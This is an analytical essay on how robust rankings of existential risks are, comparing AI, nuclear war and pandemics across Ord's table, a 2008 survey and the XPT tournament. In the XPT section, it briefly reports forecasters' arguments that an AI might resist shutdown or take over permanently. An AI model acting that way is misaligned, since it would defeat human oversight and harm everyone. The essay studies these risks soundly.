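# Does AI Stay the Top-Ranked Existential Risk When the Estimators, Questions and Averaging Rules Change?

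## What the ranking claims and what robustness means

Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole often rank them by probability, and many published rankings put artificial intelligence (AI) first, ahead of engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. A prominent example is the table in *The Precipice* (2020), where the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his personal estimate of each risk over the following hundred years. He discussed the figures in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) the week the book came out. Ord put the risk from unaligned AI, roughly an AI system whose goals clash with humanity's, at 1 in 10, and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. His estimates for nuclear war and climate change were about 1 in 1,000 each. Those for natural hazards were much lower, at 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes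 and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets.

Ord reached the 10% figure for AI by multiplying two judgements, about a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. Ord never presented such numbers as measurements, and told the interviewers that someone could read the whole book without feeling compelled to adopt them. Ord included them because a phrase like "a serious risk" leaves readers guessing how large a risk the writer means. Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen, that climate risk had fallen, that AI and pandemic risk showed no clear direction, and that none of the headline numbers had moved far.

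So Ord still stood by the ranking in 2024. Other people might not arrive at the same order, and their order might change if someone worded the question differently or averaged their answers by another rule. The ranking is robust to the extent that it stays the same when the people, the wording and the averaging rule change.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Wiblin and colleagues spoke of human extinction when they introduced the table, but Ord's estimates cover existential catastrophe, which he defines more broadly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. MichaelA's forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) lists the forms this can take as extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. An AI takeover that left a billion people alive but permanently powerless would therefore count.

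Human extinction is narrower but still needs a working definition. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) defined it as a world population below 5,000, according to a summary by Hadshar and the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute. The tournament defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Such an event would kill more than 800 million people but could leave almost 90% of humanity alive.

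Experts give higher probabilities, often much higher, when the question counts smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026, and the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The panel's figure for an AI-caused global catastrophe by the same year was 2% (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). A University of Queensland expert study (2026) counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Its experts rated 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to reach that threshold if nobody acted on them over the next five years. Comparing a 10% figure from this study with Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, a hundredfold difference, is worthless because the study's threshold for harm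 was thousands of times lower than Ord's.

The ranking can also depend on which outcome is forecast, which is the better reason to ask the same question about every risk. Nuclear war could plainly kill hundreds of millions of people, but killing everyone is harder, and Ord knows of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction. The XPT's superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-run predictions, gave forecasts consistent with this. Hadshar gives their medians for a global catastrophe by 2100 as 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. For extinction by 2100, the same forecasters gave nuclear weapons 0.074% and AI 0.38%, reversing the order.

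Deadlines matter for a similar reason. Even for extinction, those superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI when the deadline was 2030, at 0.001% against 0.0001%. In 2022 the warheads already existed, unlike the AI systems in most extinction scenarios. Forecasts by AI models also give AI a larger share of the risk when the deadline is later. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute took the median forecast of four leading models and got a 0.04% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause within twelve months, against 0.01% for one caused by AI. For a catastrophe by 2050, the figures were 8.5% and 6%. AI's share thus rises from about a quarter to about seven-tenths, though these shares are rough because medians from separate questions need not add up. The twelve-month share leaves plenty of room for another cause to rank first, but the 2050 share leaves very little.

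Forecasters who disagree greatly about the size of a risk can nearly agree when the date is distant enough. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) discusses a study in which a group worried about AI put the risk by 2100 at 25%, while a sceptical group put it at 0.1%, which is 250 times lower. Over 1,000 years, and for a wider set of bad outcomes, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptical group 30%.

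A fair comparison also needs one rule for dating slow disasters. Ord dates an existential catastrophe at the point of no return, so climate damage that dooms civilisation centuries later counts from the moment it became unstoppable. A question about deaths within five years would miss such a catastrophe. The estimates also have to make the same assumption about how much people do to reduce the risks. Ord's total for all risks together, 1 in 6, already allows for people starting to take the dangers seriously. Ord's figure is about 1 in 3 if the world mostly keeps ignoring them. The Queensland experts' answers assume that the world takes no action at all.

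The boundaries between risks are harder to settle. MichaelA could not tell whether Ord's "unaligned AI" covers a system that obeys a malicious owner, or one that upsets nuclear strategy as a side effect. If a terrorist designs a virus with an AI system's help, one estimator might count the deaths under AI and another under pandemics. In Ord's table, AI is only three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe, so if there are enough such cases, how they are classified could decide which risk ranks first.

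### Order, gap and level

A ranking combines three claims that can fail separately. The order is which risk comes first, which second, and so on. The gap is how far the first risk leads the second, best expressed as a ratio. The level is the size of the probabilities themselves. Only the top row of the table below contains real figures.

| | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | First place and its lead |
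|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1,000 | AI, 3 to 1 |
| Hypothetical forecaster A | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | AI, 3 to 1 |
| Hypothetical forecaster B | 1 in 10 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,000 | AI, 1.1 to 1 |
| Hypothetical forecaster C | 1 in 40 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1,000 | Pandemics, 1.3 to 1 |

Forecaster A gives every risk a probability a thousand times lower than Ord does, but the order of the risks and the ratios between them are the same. Forecaster C differs from Ord on only one estimate, by a factor of four, and that is enough to move AI out of first place. So a group's much lower probability for AI is not evidence against Ord's ranking until we know what probabilities the same group gives pandemics and nuclear war.

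Very high estimates are an exception. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, without claiming precision. Humanity can die out only once, so an estimate that high leaves almost no room for a likelier cause of extinction. An estimate of 1 in 10 does leave room for one, and an estimate of 1 in 10,000 leaves much more.

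Ord's own margin of error gives a first idea of which parts of the ranking are fragile. In the caption to his table, which MichaelA quotes, Ord warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a factor of about three is half of one, the most that rounding to the nearest power of ten can shift a number. If the AI estimate is divided by three and the engineered pandemic estimate is multiplied by three, they swap places exactly. If the AI estimate is divided by three and the nuclear war estimate is multiplied by three, AI still leads by about eleven to one. MichaelA found a factor of three surprisingly confident for questions of this kind, and with a factor of ten either way, AI and nuclear war would tie.

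Errors need not be in opposite directions, though. Someone who overestimates how fragile civilisation is in general will probably overestimate all the risks together, which leaves the ratios between them roughly unchanged. A mistake about AI in particular doesn't cancel out this way, so it distorts the ratios between AI and the other risks.

AI ranks first in both Ord's estimates and those of the XPT superforecasters, but the superforecasters give it a lower level of risk and a smaller gap over nuclear war. Their AI figure is some 26 times lower than Ord's. Ord's ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is 100 to 1, while theirs, for extinction by 2100, is about 5 to 1. So Hadshar's statement that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks while disagreeing about their absolute size does not hold for AI and nuclear war. Second place also differs, since the superforecasters rate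 nuclear weapons above engineered pathogens. Part of the 26-fold drop must come from the question, because Ord estimated existential catastrophe over a full century and the superforecasters estimated extinction by 2100.

### The people and the averages

The estimates come from groups that know very different things. AI safety specialists, such as Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, work on keeping advanced AI under control. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Hubinger as giving more than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. AI researchers are a much larger group who build or study AI systems and may never have worked on catastrophes. Superforecasters have the best forecasting record, but they earned it mainly on short-term geopolitical and economic questions. Specialists in other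 dangers, such as epidemiologists or scholars of nuclear strategy, know one risk in the table well. A "domain expert" is anyone answering about their own field, so an AI researcher is a domain expert on AI and a layperson on smallpox. Most members of the public have no specialist knowledge of any of the risks and no professional stake in the answer.

Ranking the risks for a whole group requires reducing its answers to one number per risk, and the method used can change which risk comes first. Suppose five people put AI at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%, and all five put engineered pandemics at 2%. The median for AI is 1%, so pandemics come first. The mean for AI is 11.3%, nearly all of it from the 50% estimate, so AI comes first. A within-person ranking instead uses the order in which each respondent placed the risks. In this example, two of the five put AI first.

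The spread, which measures how far respondents disagree, is the 95th percentile of their answers divided by the 5th. Ninety-five per cent of answers fall at or below the 95th percentile, and 5% fall at or below the 5th. If the spread is 10, a fairly worried respondent's estimate is 10 times a fairly relaxed one's. If it is 1,000, their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, and any single "group estimate" leaves out most of the range of opinion.

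### Why events cannot settle the order

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, held vague experts accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. As Harford points out, waiting is little use when the forecast is that everyone dies. We would also learn little if humanity survived to 2120. Suppose one person had put the chance of AI causing extinction by then at 1 in 10, and another at 1 in 10,000. The first gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.99%, so survival would favour the second forecast by only 1.11 to 1, which is barely enough to change anyone's mind.

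Humanity's long survival limits how large the natural risks at the bottom of the ranking can plausibly be. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the record implies a natural risk below about 1 in 2,000 per century. There is no such record for engineered viruses or machines more intelligent than people, the risks competing for first place.

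Smaller disasters can be observed, and Harford thinks that losses of money or of a thousand lives might well reveal something about the larger risks. But the superforecasters ranked the risks differently for the death of a tenth of humanity than for the death of nearly everyone, so a ranking based on accidents that kill a thousand people may not hold for the larger risks either. Irving expects the most basic disputes about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course. Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, also told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

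The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from groups and methods that are each flawed in some way. AI safety specialists may overrate AI because worry about it drew them into the field. Superforecasters may underrate anything without precedent. Specialists in other risks may overrate the ones they study, and members of the public may have little feel for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If all these groups rank AI first, no single flaw is likely to explain the result, but if only the AI safety specialists do, the worry that drew them into the field might explain it.

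That reasoning depends on the groups having formed their views separately. In the comments on the forum post, MichaelA asked what it would mean if other careful estimates resembled Ord's. The similarity could support the view that the figures are about right, or it could be a sign of anchoring, in which a number that estimators have already seen pulls their own estimates toward it. Ten estimates would be weaker evidence if the people who made them had all read Ord's table first.

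## Tables compiled by existential-risk researchers

Very few researchers have given numerical estimates for several existential risks. Michael Aird (2020), who commented on Ord's table as MichaelA, began collecting published estimates in a public spreadsheet in spring 2020. By late May it held nine estimates of the overall risk from AI, but only four of their sources also gave a figure for engineered diseases.

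*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the oldest of the four sets of estimates, a conference poll. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong followed in 2015 with a report for the Global Challenges Foundation. The other two are Ord's table in *The Precipice* and James Fodor's critical review of that book, which re-estimates only Ord's AI and engineered-pandemic entries.

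| Source | Outcome and period | AI | Highest other named risk | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction before 2100 | 5% | Nanotechnology weapons, 5% | Joint first |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | Extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years | 0–10% | Ecological catastrophe, 0.5% | Anywhere from first to last |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | Engineered pandemics, about 3% | First |
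| Fodor | Existential catastrophe (AI) or extinction (pandemics) within 100 years | 0.05% | Engineered pandemics, 0.0002% | First of two |

### How Ord reached his figures

Ord got 10% for AI by multiplying a 50% chance of building something more intelligent than humanity by a 20% chance of losing control. In the interview that Aird quotes, Ord said that the typical AI expert and the general public both put the first chance at about 50%. For the second, he pointed to the researchers trying to align AI with human values, who find the work extremely difficult and are "not that hopeful about it". Because Ord's figure partly reflects the opinions of AI researchers, a survey of AI researchers that roughly agrees with it is a weaker independent check than it seems.

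Ord estimated the risk from nuclear war the same way, giving a 5% chance of a full-scale war in the next century and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. He had expected a higher total before he did the research.

These factors show which estimates would have to change to reorder the table. Even if a full-scale nuclear war were certain, Ord's 2% would leave nuclear risk at a fifth of his AI risk. Engineered pandemics are much closer to AI. If the chance of building such a system stays at 50% but the chance of staying in control rises from 80% to about 93%, AI risk falls to 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics. I doubt anyone can defend 80% over 93% with much confidence.

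AI would still rank first in Ord's table if all the other risks were merged into one category. Their sum, including his catch-all entries for unforeseen man-made risks (1 in 30) and "other" man-made risks (1 in 50), is about 9%, slightly below his estimate for AI alone.

### The 2008 Oxford survey

Sandberg and Bostrom circulated their questionnaire at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford in July 2008. The respondents were mainly academics who studied one catastrophic risk or another, so this was not a poll of AI specialists. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people answered. They asked for a best guess at the chance of each disaster before 2100, at three levels of severity, and reported these medians:

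| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

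AI ranks seventh of eight for a million deaths, joint fifth for a billion and joint first for extinction. The median estimate for AI is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that respondents thought an AI disaster would probably be either contained or total.

AI's tie with molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical building of devices atom by atom, depends on how the questionnaire divided the risks. It listed nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents separately, and a single combined entry would probably have ranked above AI. "All wars" is one point lower and overlaps with two other rows, because it includes nuclear wars and could include wars fought with nanotechnology weapons. The questionnaire did not list climate change, but several respondents added climate-induced disasters as a separate risk.

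Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero. That would matter most for speculative technologies, because someone who thinks superintelligent AI is a fantasy is more likely to skip a question about it than one about war. They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger more total probability when a questionnaire splits it into parts.

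Nanotechnology shared the top of the table in 2008, at 5%, but its later fall suggests that a top ranking may not last. Pamlin and Armstrong then gave it 0.01%. In 2020, Ord gave it no separate entry. He put it in an "other" group with dystopias, alien contact and two further risks, and gave all five together 1 in 50. No catastrophe, near miss or experiment had tested the 5% estimate in the meantime, though there was a decent reason to revise it, since AI was advancing quickly and molecular nanotechnology was not.

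### Which methods lie behind the numbers

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024; first published in 2020) reviews 67 estimates across 13 kinds of hazard. It sorts the estimates by method and gives each method an informal grade, but does not rank the hazards.

| Method | How it produces a number | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Hazards it has covered |
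|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasons from humanity's place in its own history | Very low | Very low | Existential risk overall |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Extends the record of smaller or past events | Low | Low | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space hazards, physics experiments, asteroids |
| Fault trees | Combines the probabilities of the steps to a failure | Medium | Low | Nuclear war, AI |
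| Bayesian networks | As fault trees, but lets the steps depend on one another | High to medium | High | None |
| Adapted large-scale models | Reworks existing scientific models | High | High | Pandemics, climate change, asteroids |
| Individual opinion | One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | Existential risk overall, climate change, asteroids, nuclear war |
| Opinion surveys | Averages many judgements | Medium | Low | AI, nuclear war, existential risk overall |
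| Weighted aggregation | Gives better judges more weight | Low to medium | Low | None |
| Structured elicitation | Trains experts, or has them compare reasons and revise | High to medium | Medium | Pandemics, nuclear war, existential risk overall |
| Prediction markets | Lets people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Existential risk overall |

About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI, including the one that used a fault tree. For asteroids, by contrast, researchers can count past impacts and track the objects now in orbit.

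This makes it risky to rank hazards by taking the best available estimate of each from a different source. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie extrapolated from past biological attacks and got an annual chance of existential catastrophe of about 0.00019%, or roughly 0.02% over a century. That is some 175 times lower than Ord's figure for engineered pandemics. If it replaces Ord's figure in a comparison with his 10% for AI, AI's lead grows from 3 to 1 to about 500 to 1, but much of the growth comes from the change of method. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction too. That estimate would also be nearly useless, because the worry is about systems that do not exist yet.

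Tables by a single estimator or group are better in this respect because the same people judge every row. But their estimates for the leading risks are still entirely opinion. Using a model doesn't guarantee agreement either. Beard and colleagues cite two teams who applied the same simple model to the risk of a pandemic starting from laboratory work on influenza, and their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

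### How many separate sources there are

Later compilations repeatedly reuse Ord's figures and the 2008 medians. The main sheet of Aird's May 2020 spreadsheet has 35 entries under AI, biological risks, nanotechnology, nuclear war and climate change. Fourteen come from Ord or the 2008 survey, and another six come from Pamlin and Armstrong. Beard and colleagues list the 2008 survey as five separate sources, one for each kind of hazard they took from it. A reader who counts entries will therefore count the same questionnaire several times.

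Copying can also add mistakes. Aird notes that Beard and colleagues' appendix describes the 2008 predictions as having no time frame, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom asked about disasters before 2100. In one adapted copy of the spreadsheet, someone added quality weights and gave the 2008 survey's estimate of total risk a 10 and Ord's a 1, perhaps because a survey pools many people's estimates. But 10 is a high weight for a survey with an unstated number of respondents.

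Copying a table adds no new evidence. Suppose each independent table is twice as likely to put AI first if AI really is the largest risk as it is if AI is not. Ten independent tables that put AI first then multiply the odds that it is the largest risk by 1,024. If five of the ten are copies of one original and five are copies of another, they multiply the odds by only 4. Similarly, if all the estimates have equally large errors, averaging ten independent ones cuts the variance to a tenth of a single estimate's, while averaging five copies each of two independent originals cuts it only to half.

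The two originals may be worth fewer than two independent estimates. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 1.3, and some correlation is likely because the estimators moved in the same circle. Ord, Sandberg, Bostrom and Armstrong all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Aird warns in both the earlier and 2023 versions of the database that many estimators had probably seen each other's numbers and talked at length.

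The two most-copied originals differ slightly on where AI ranks. Ord puts it first, while the 2008 respondents put it level with nanotechnology weapons. If a later table draws on these two and puts AI alone at the top, it is repeating Ord's ranking.

### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, argues that Ord gives far too little support for his pandemic figures, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. Thorstad goes through Ord's evidence piece by piece. Laboratory escapes are real, but a thousand-page report commissioned by the US government on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous modelled at most 80 million deaths and did not mention existential risk. The Soviet bioweapons programme employed 9,000 scientists and, according to an expert Thorstad quotes, never produced a weapon that would have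 changed the outcome of a battle. Ord's discussion of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that used nerve gas and tried to weaponise anthrax, concerns whether anyone would want to destroy humanity. The missing step, for Thorstad, is an argument that such a group could soon do it. (Thorstad denies that the cult even wanted to.)

Thorstad said that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. One commenter replied that the right comparison is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier than COVID-19. The commenter also noted that amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of that yet. Both replies seem fair to me, but neither justifies an estimate of 1 in 30. They show that the risk could be higher than the historical record suggests, while Thorstad's complaint is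 that Ord never shows how much higher. Thorstad's appeal to a sceptical expert consensus is also weaker than it sounds, because in this post it rests on a few studies and quoted experts rather than a survey.

If Thorstad is right about pandemics, AI's lead in Ord's ranking grows, because the second-ranked risk shrinks while the AI estimate stays the same. Thorstad's series also disputes high estimates of climate risk and an influential report on power-seeking AI. If all of these estimates are too high by similar factors, correcting them would lower the numbers without changing their order. AI would lose first place only if its estimate were more inflated than the others.

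Fodor's estimate for AI is 200 times lower than Ord's, and the estimate for engineered pandemics is nearly 17,000 times lower, so AI's lead over pandemics grows from 3 to 1 to 250 to 1. Yet Fodor's 0.05% for AI is below the 0.1% that Ord gives nuclear war and climate change each, so AI would rank behind both if Fodor's two numbers replaced Ord's and the rest of Ord's table stayed the same. I would not read much into that combined ranking, since a critic that severe might well cut the other entries too. Fodor considered only one route from AI to catastrophe and asked readers not to take the estimates very seriously.

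*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) challenges the ranking more directly, by appealing to the optimizer's curse, a statistical effect of ranking uncertain estimates. If every estimate contains some random error, the top one is disproportionately likely to be there because of a large upward error, and the risks with the widest errors are the most likely to rank first. In titotal's simulation, the top risk was overestimated by a median factor of more than 50,000, but that number depends heavily on assumptions about how large the errors are. The direction of the bias is more believable than its size. The bias matters for AI in particular because the estimates Aird collected for AI run from 0.05% to 50%, excluding the bottom of Pamlin and Armstrong's range, and a risk that uncertain could top a table partly by luck.

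## Forecasting tournaments and platforms

Most of the published tables come from a few people who knew one another. The XPT is better evidence because it put the same questions, with pages of definitions, to 169 people, more than half of them generalists. However, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the XPT numbers don't reflect any later changes in opinion.

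### How the XPT worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Hadshar reverses the numbers. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's results include answers from 88 superforecasters on AI. The superforecasters had earned the label in a 2015 study or been top performers in later short-run tournaments. The organisers found the experts through advertising, academic departments, research labs and existential risk organisations. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI and 14 in biological risk, and Karger recalled "10ish" nuclear specialists in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published.

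Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, describes how the tournament ran. Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put them into online groups, keeping superforecasters and experts separate. Next, they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, let the two sides argue, and collected individual forecasts again. The published medians for AI and nuclear war come from the fourth and final stage. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

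It is hard to pay people for accuracy on questions that won't be settled until 2100, and impossible if humanity is extinct by then. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the score depended on that prediction. Someone who privately put AI extinction at 10% could still score well by predicting that most superforecasters would give a far lower figure. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments, to see whether the two sides could persuade each other.

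Participants in the tournament debated AI and nuclear risks for months, but they answered the pathogen questions only in short surveys before and after it, without written reasons. The organizers' funders worried that a debate about how a disease could kill everyone might give someone dangerous ideas. Only seven of the 14 biological-risk experts completed the second survey, which supplies the published figures.

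The XPT was also not fully independent of the earlier tables, because its background reading on AI listed seven previous estimates: four of 5%, one of 1 in 10, one of 0–10% and one of 0.05%. The AI experts' eventual median for extinction was 3%, not far from the middle of that list. The superforecasters' 0.38% was about 13 times lower than 5%, so they did not simply copy the estimates they had read.

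### The medians for 2100

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, domain experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

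The experts' 8% for nuclear catastrophe comes from a blog post, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023). The post misstates the experts' total as 28.95%, but its other figures for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens match the organisers'.

AI ranks first in three of the four columns. Superforecasters rate extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, and domain experts rate it three times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens.

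Summaries differ on which risk ranks second among the experts. On the published medians for extinction, engineered pathogens come second, at 1% among the biology specialists, ahead of nuclear war, at 0.55% among the nuclear specialists. But the 1% is the median of seven people's answers, and one or two different respondents could have moved it below 0.55%. Williams writes that every group in the tournament, domain experts included, thought biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause a catastrophe or extinction, which matches the published medians for catastrophe but not for extinction.

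The superforecasters' ranking of the second-largest risk was also unstable. Between the first and second surveys, they cut their estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens by about a factor of ten. The earlier estimate must have been near 0.1%, about the same as their final estimate for nuclear war.

The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, both kinds of pathogen and natural hazards such as asteroids (0.0043%) also add up to only about 0.47%, yet they put extinction from all causes at 1%. Although the organisers asked about the total separately, the missing half is larger than the AI figure. Climate change could account for some of it, because the tournament had no separate question on extinction from climate change. The XPT results therefore put AI first only among the listed causes, and can't be used to tell whether it outranks climate change.

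### Why nuclear war leads at one threshold and AI at the other

The superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI for catastrophe and behind it for extinction. Dividing each extinction estimate by the matching catastrophe estimate shows where the reversal comes from. The result is roughly the chance that a catastrophe of that kind, once it happens, goes on to kill nearly everyone. (Only roughly, because a ratio of two medians is not the median of anyone's ratio.)

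| Cause | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 25% |
| Nuclear war | 2% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 33% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe, but an AI catastrophe about ten times as likely to end in human extinction if it happened. The written arguments that Hadshar collects help to explain this. Several teams stressed how hard it would be to kill people in remote places, and doubted that an AI system would have much reason to try. Others replied that such a system might try to stop humans from shutting it down, or might use up resources that people need to live, and that it would only have to succeed once. Countries fighting a nuclear war would have no comparable reason to continue until everyone was dead.

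The remote-places argument matters less for existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, which includes a permanent takeover that leaves survivors. The XPT had no question about that outcome. If it had included one, AI's lead over nuclear war would probably have been larger, since hardly anyone expects a nuclear war to result in a permanent ruler.

At the lower threshold the superforecasters kept nuclear war first at every date:

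| Catastrophe by | AI | Nuclear war | Nuclear lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.50% | 50 to 1 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 1.9 to 1 |

Nuclear war's lead over AI shrinks in relative terms for later dates, but a later deadline might not have erased it. Between 2050 and 2100, the median forecast rises by about 2.2 percentage points for nuclear war and 1.4 for AI.

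The XPT superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war may be too high. They gave a 1.83% chance to a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a study with the Open Nuclear Network, a non-profit that works on reducing nuclear risk, in which a different set of superforecasters gave a 1% chance to one that kills at least 10 million by 2045. The five extra years cannot explain the difference, since 800 million deaths cannot be more likely than 10 million. If the later group was closer to the truth, nuclear war's lead over AI at mid-century mostly disappears.

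### Who the "domain experts" are

In the domain-expert column, AI specialists gave the AI figure, nuclear specialists the nuclear figure and biology specialists the pathogen figures. AI comes first in the column, followed by pathogens and then nuclear war, but it is possible that no one in the tournament ranked them that way. If AI specialists overestimate the risk from their own subject more than nuclear specialists do, AI will rank too high in the column even when every specialist answers honestly.

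The superforecasters' answers can be used to check this because they cover every row. AI specialists put the probability of extinction from AI about 8 times as high as the superforecasters did, and nuclear specialists put the probability of extinction from nuclear war about 7 times as high. These ratios are nearly the same, so AI's 5-to-1 lead over nuclear war for extinction does not seem to depend on AI specialists being unusually alarmed about their own field, though it could still depend on something the specialists and superforecasters share. The gap is much larger for biology specialists, whose figure for engineered pathogens is 100 times the superforecasters'.

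This check is less favorable to AI for catastrophe. The AI specialists' estimate is 5.6 times the superforecasters', while the nuclear specialists' estimate is only twice the superforecasters'. That difference is why AI ranks above nuclear war in the experts' catastrophe column.

The biology specialists' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, lower than the superforecasters'. Yet they gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two questions, or that they had in mind routes the narrower questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. In the second case, part of the risk the experts ranked second is AI risk.

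The headline column gives the nuclear and biology specialists' estimates only for their own subjects, so it doesn't show whether they ranked AI first. Williams does report the order for two other groups: non-domain experts, who answered about fields other than their own (for AI, they include the nuclear and biology specialists), and general existential-risk experts, who study such risks as a whole. Both groups ranked biological risk below AI and below nuclear war, for catastrophe and for extinction, so it was not only AI specialists who considered AI more dangerous than pathogens. That ranking doesn't show whether these groups put AI above nuclear war.

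Hadshar reports that the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these dangers. The experts gave AI the largest share every time, in surveys before and after the tournament. Fewer than half of the experts were AI specialists, so others probably shared the preference, although a minority that gave AI nearly everything could produce the same totals. The superforecasters also gave AI the largest share, except on the $50 billion question in the final survey, where they put nuclear risk first. People may favour AI with a small extra sum because they think others have neglected it. That motive does not apply to the $50 billion question, and the superforecasters' final answers to it followed the order they had given for catastrophe.

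### Four months without agreement

The organisers had hoped that the two sides would learn from each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's mind. They argue that participants who were carefully weighing weak evidence about the future should have changed their views, but that people who look for evidence confirming their views might well keep them, especially when nothing will prove them wrong for decades. They also found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

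Participants offered more ordinary reasons. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question by the time it came. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate for such a complicated subject, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the people best able to rebut many of the arguments may never have seen them.

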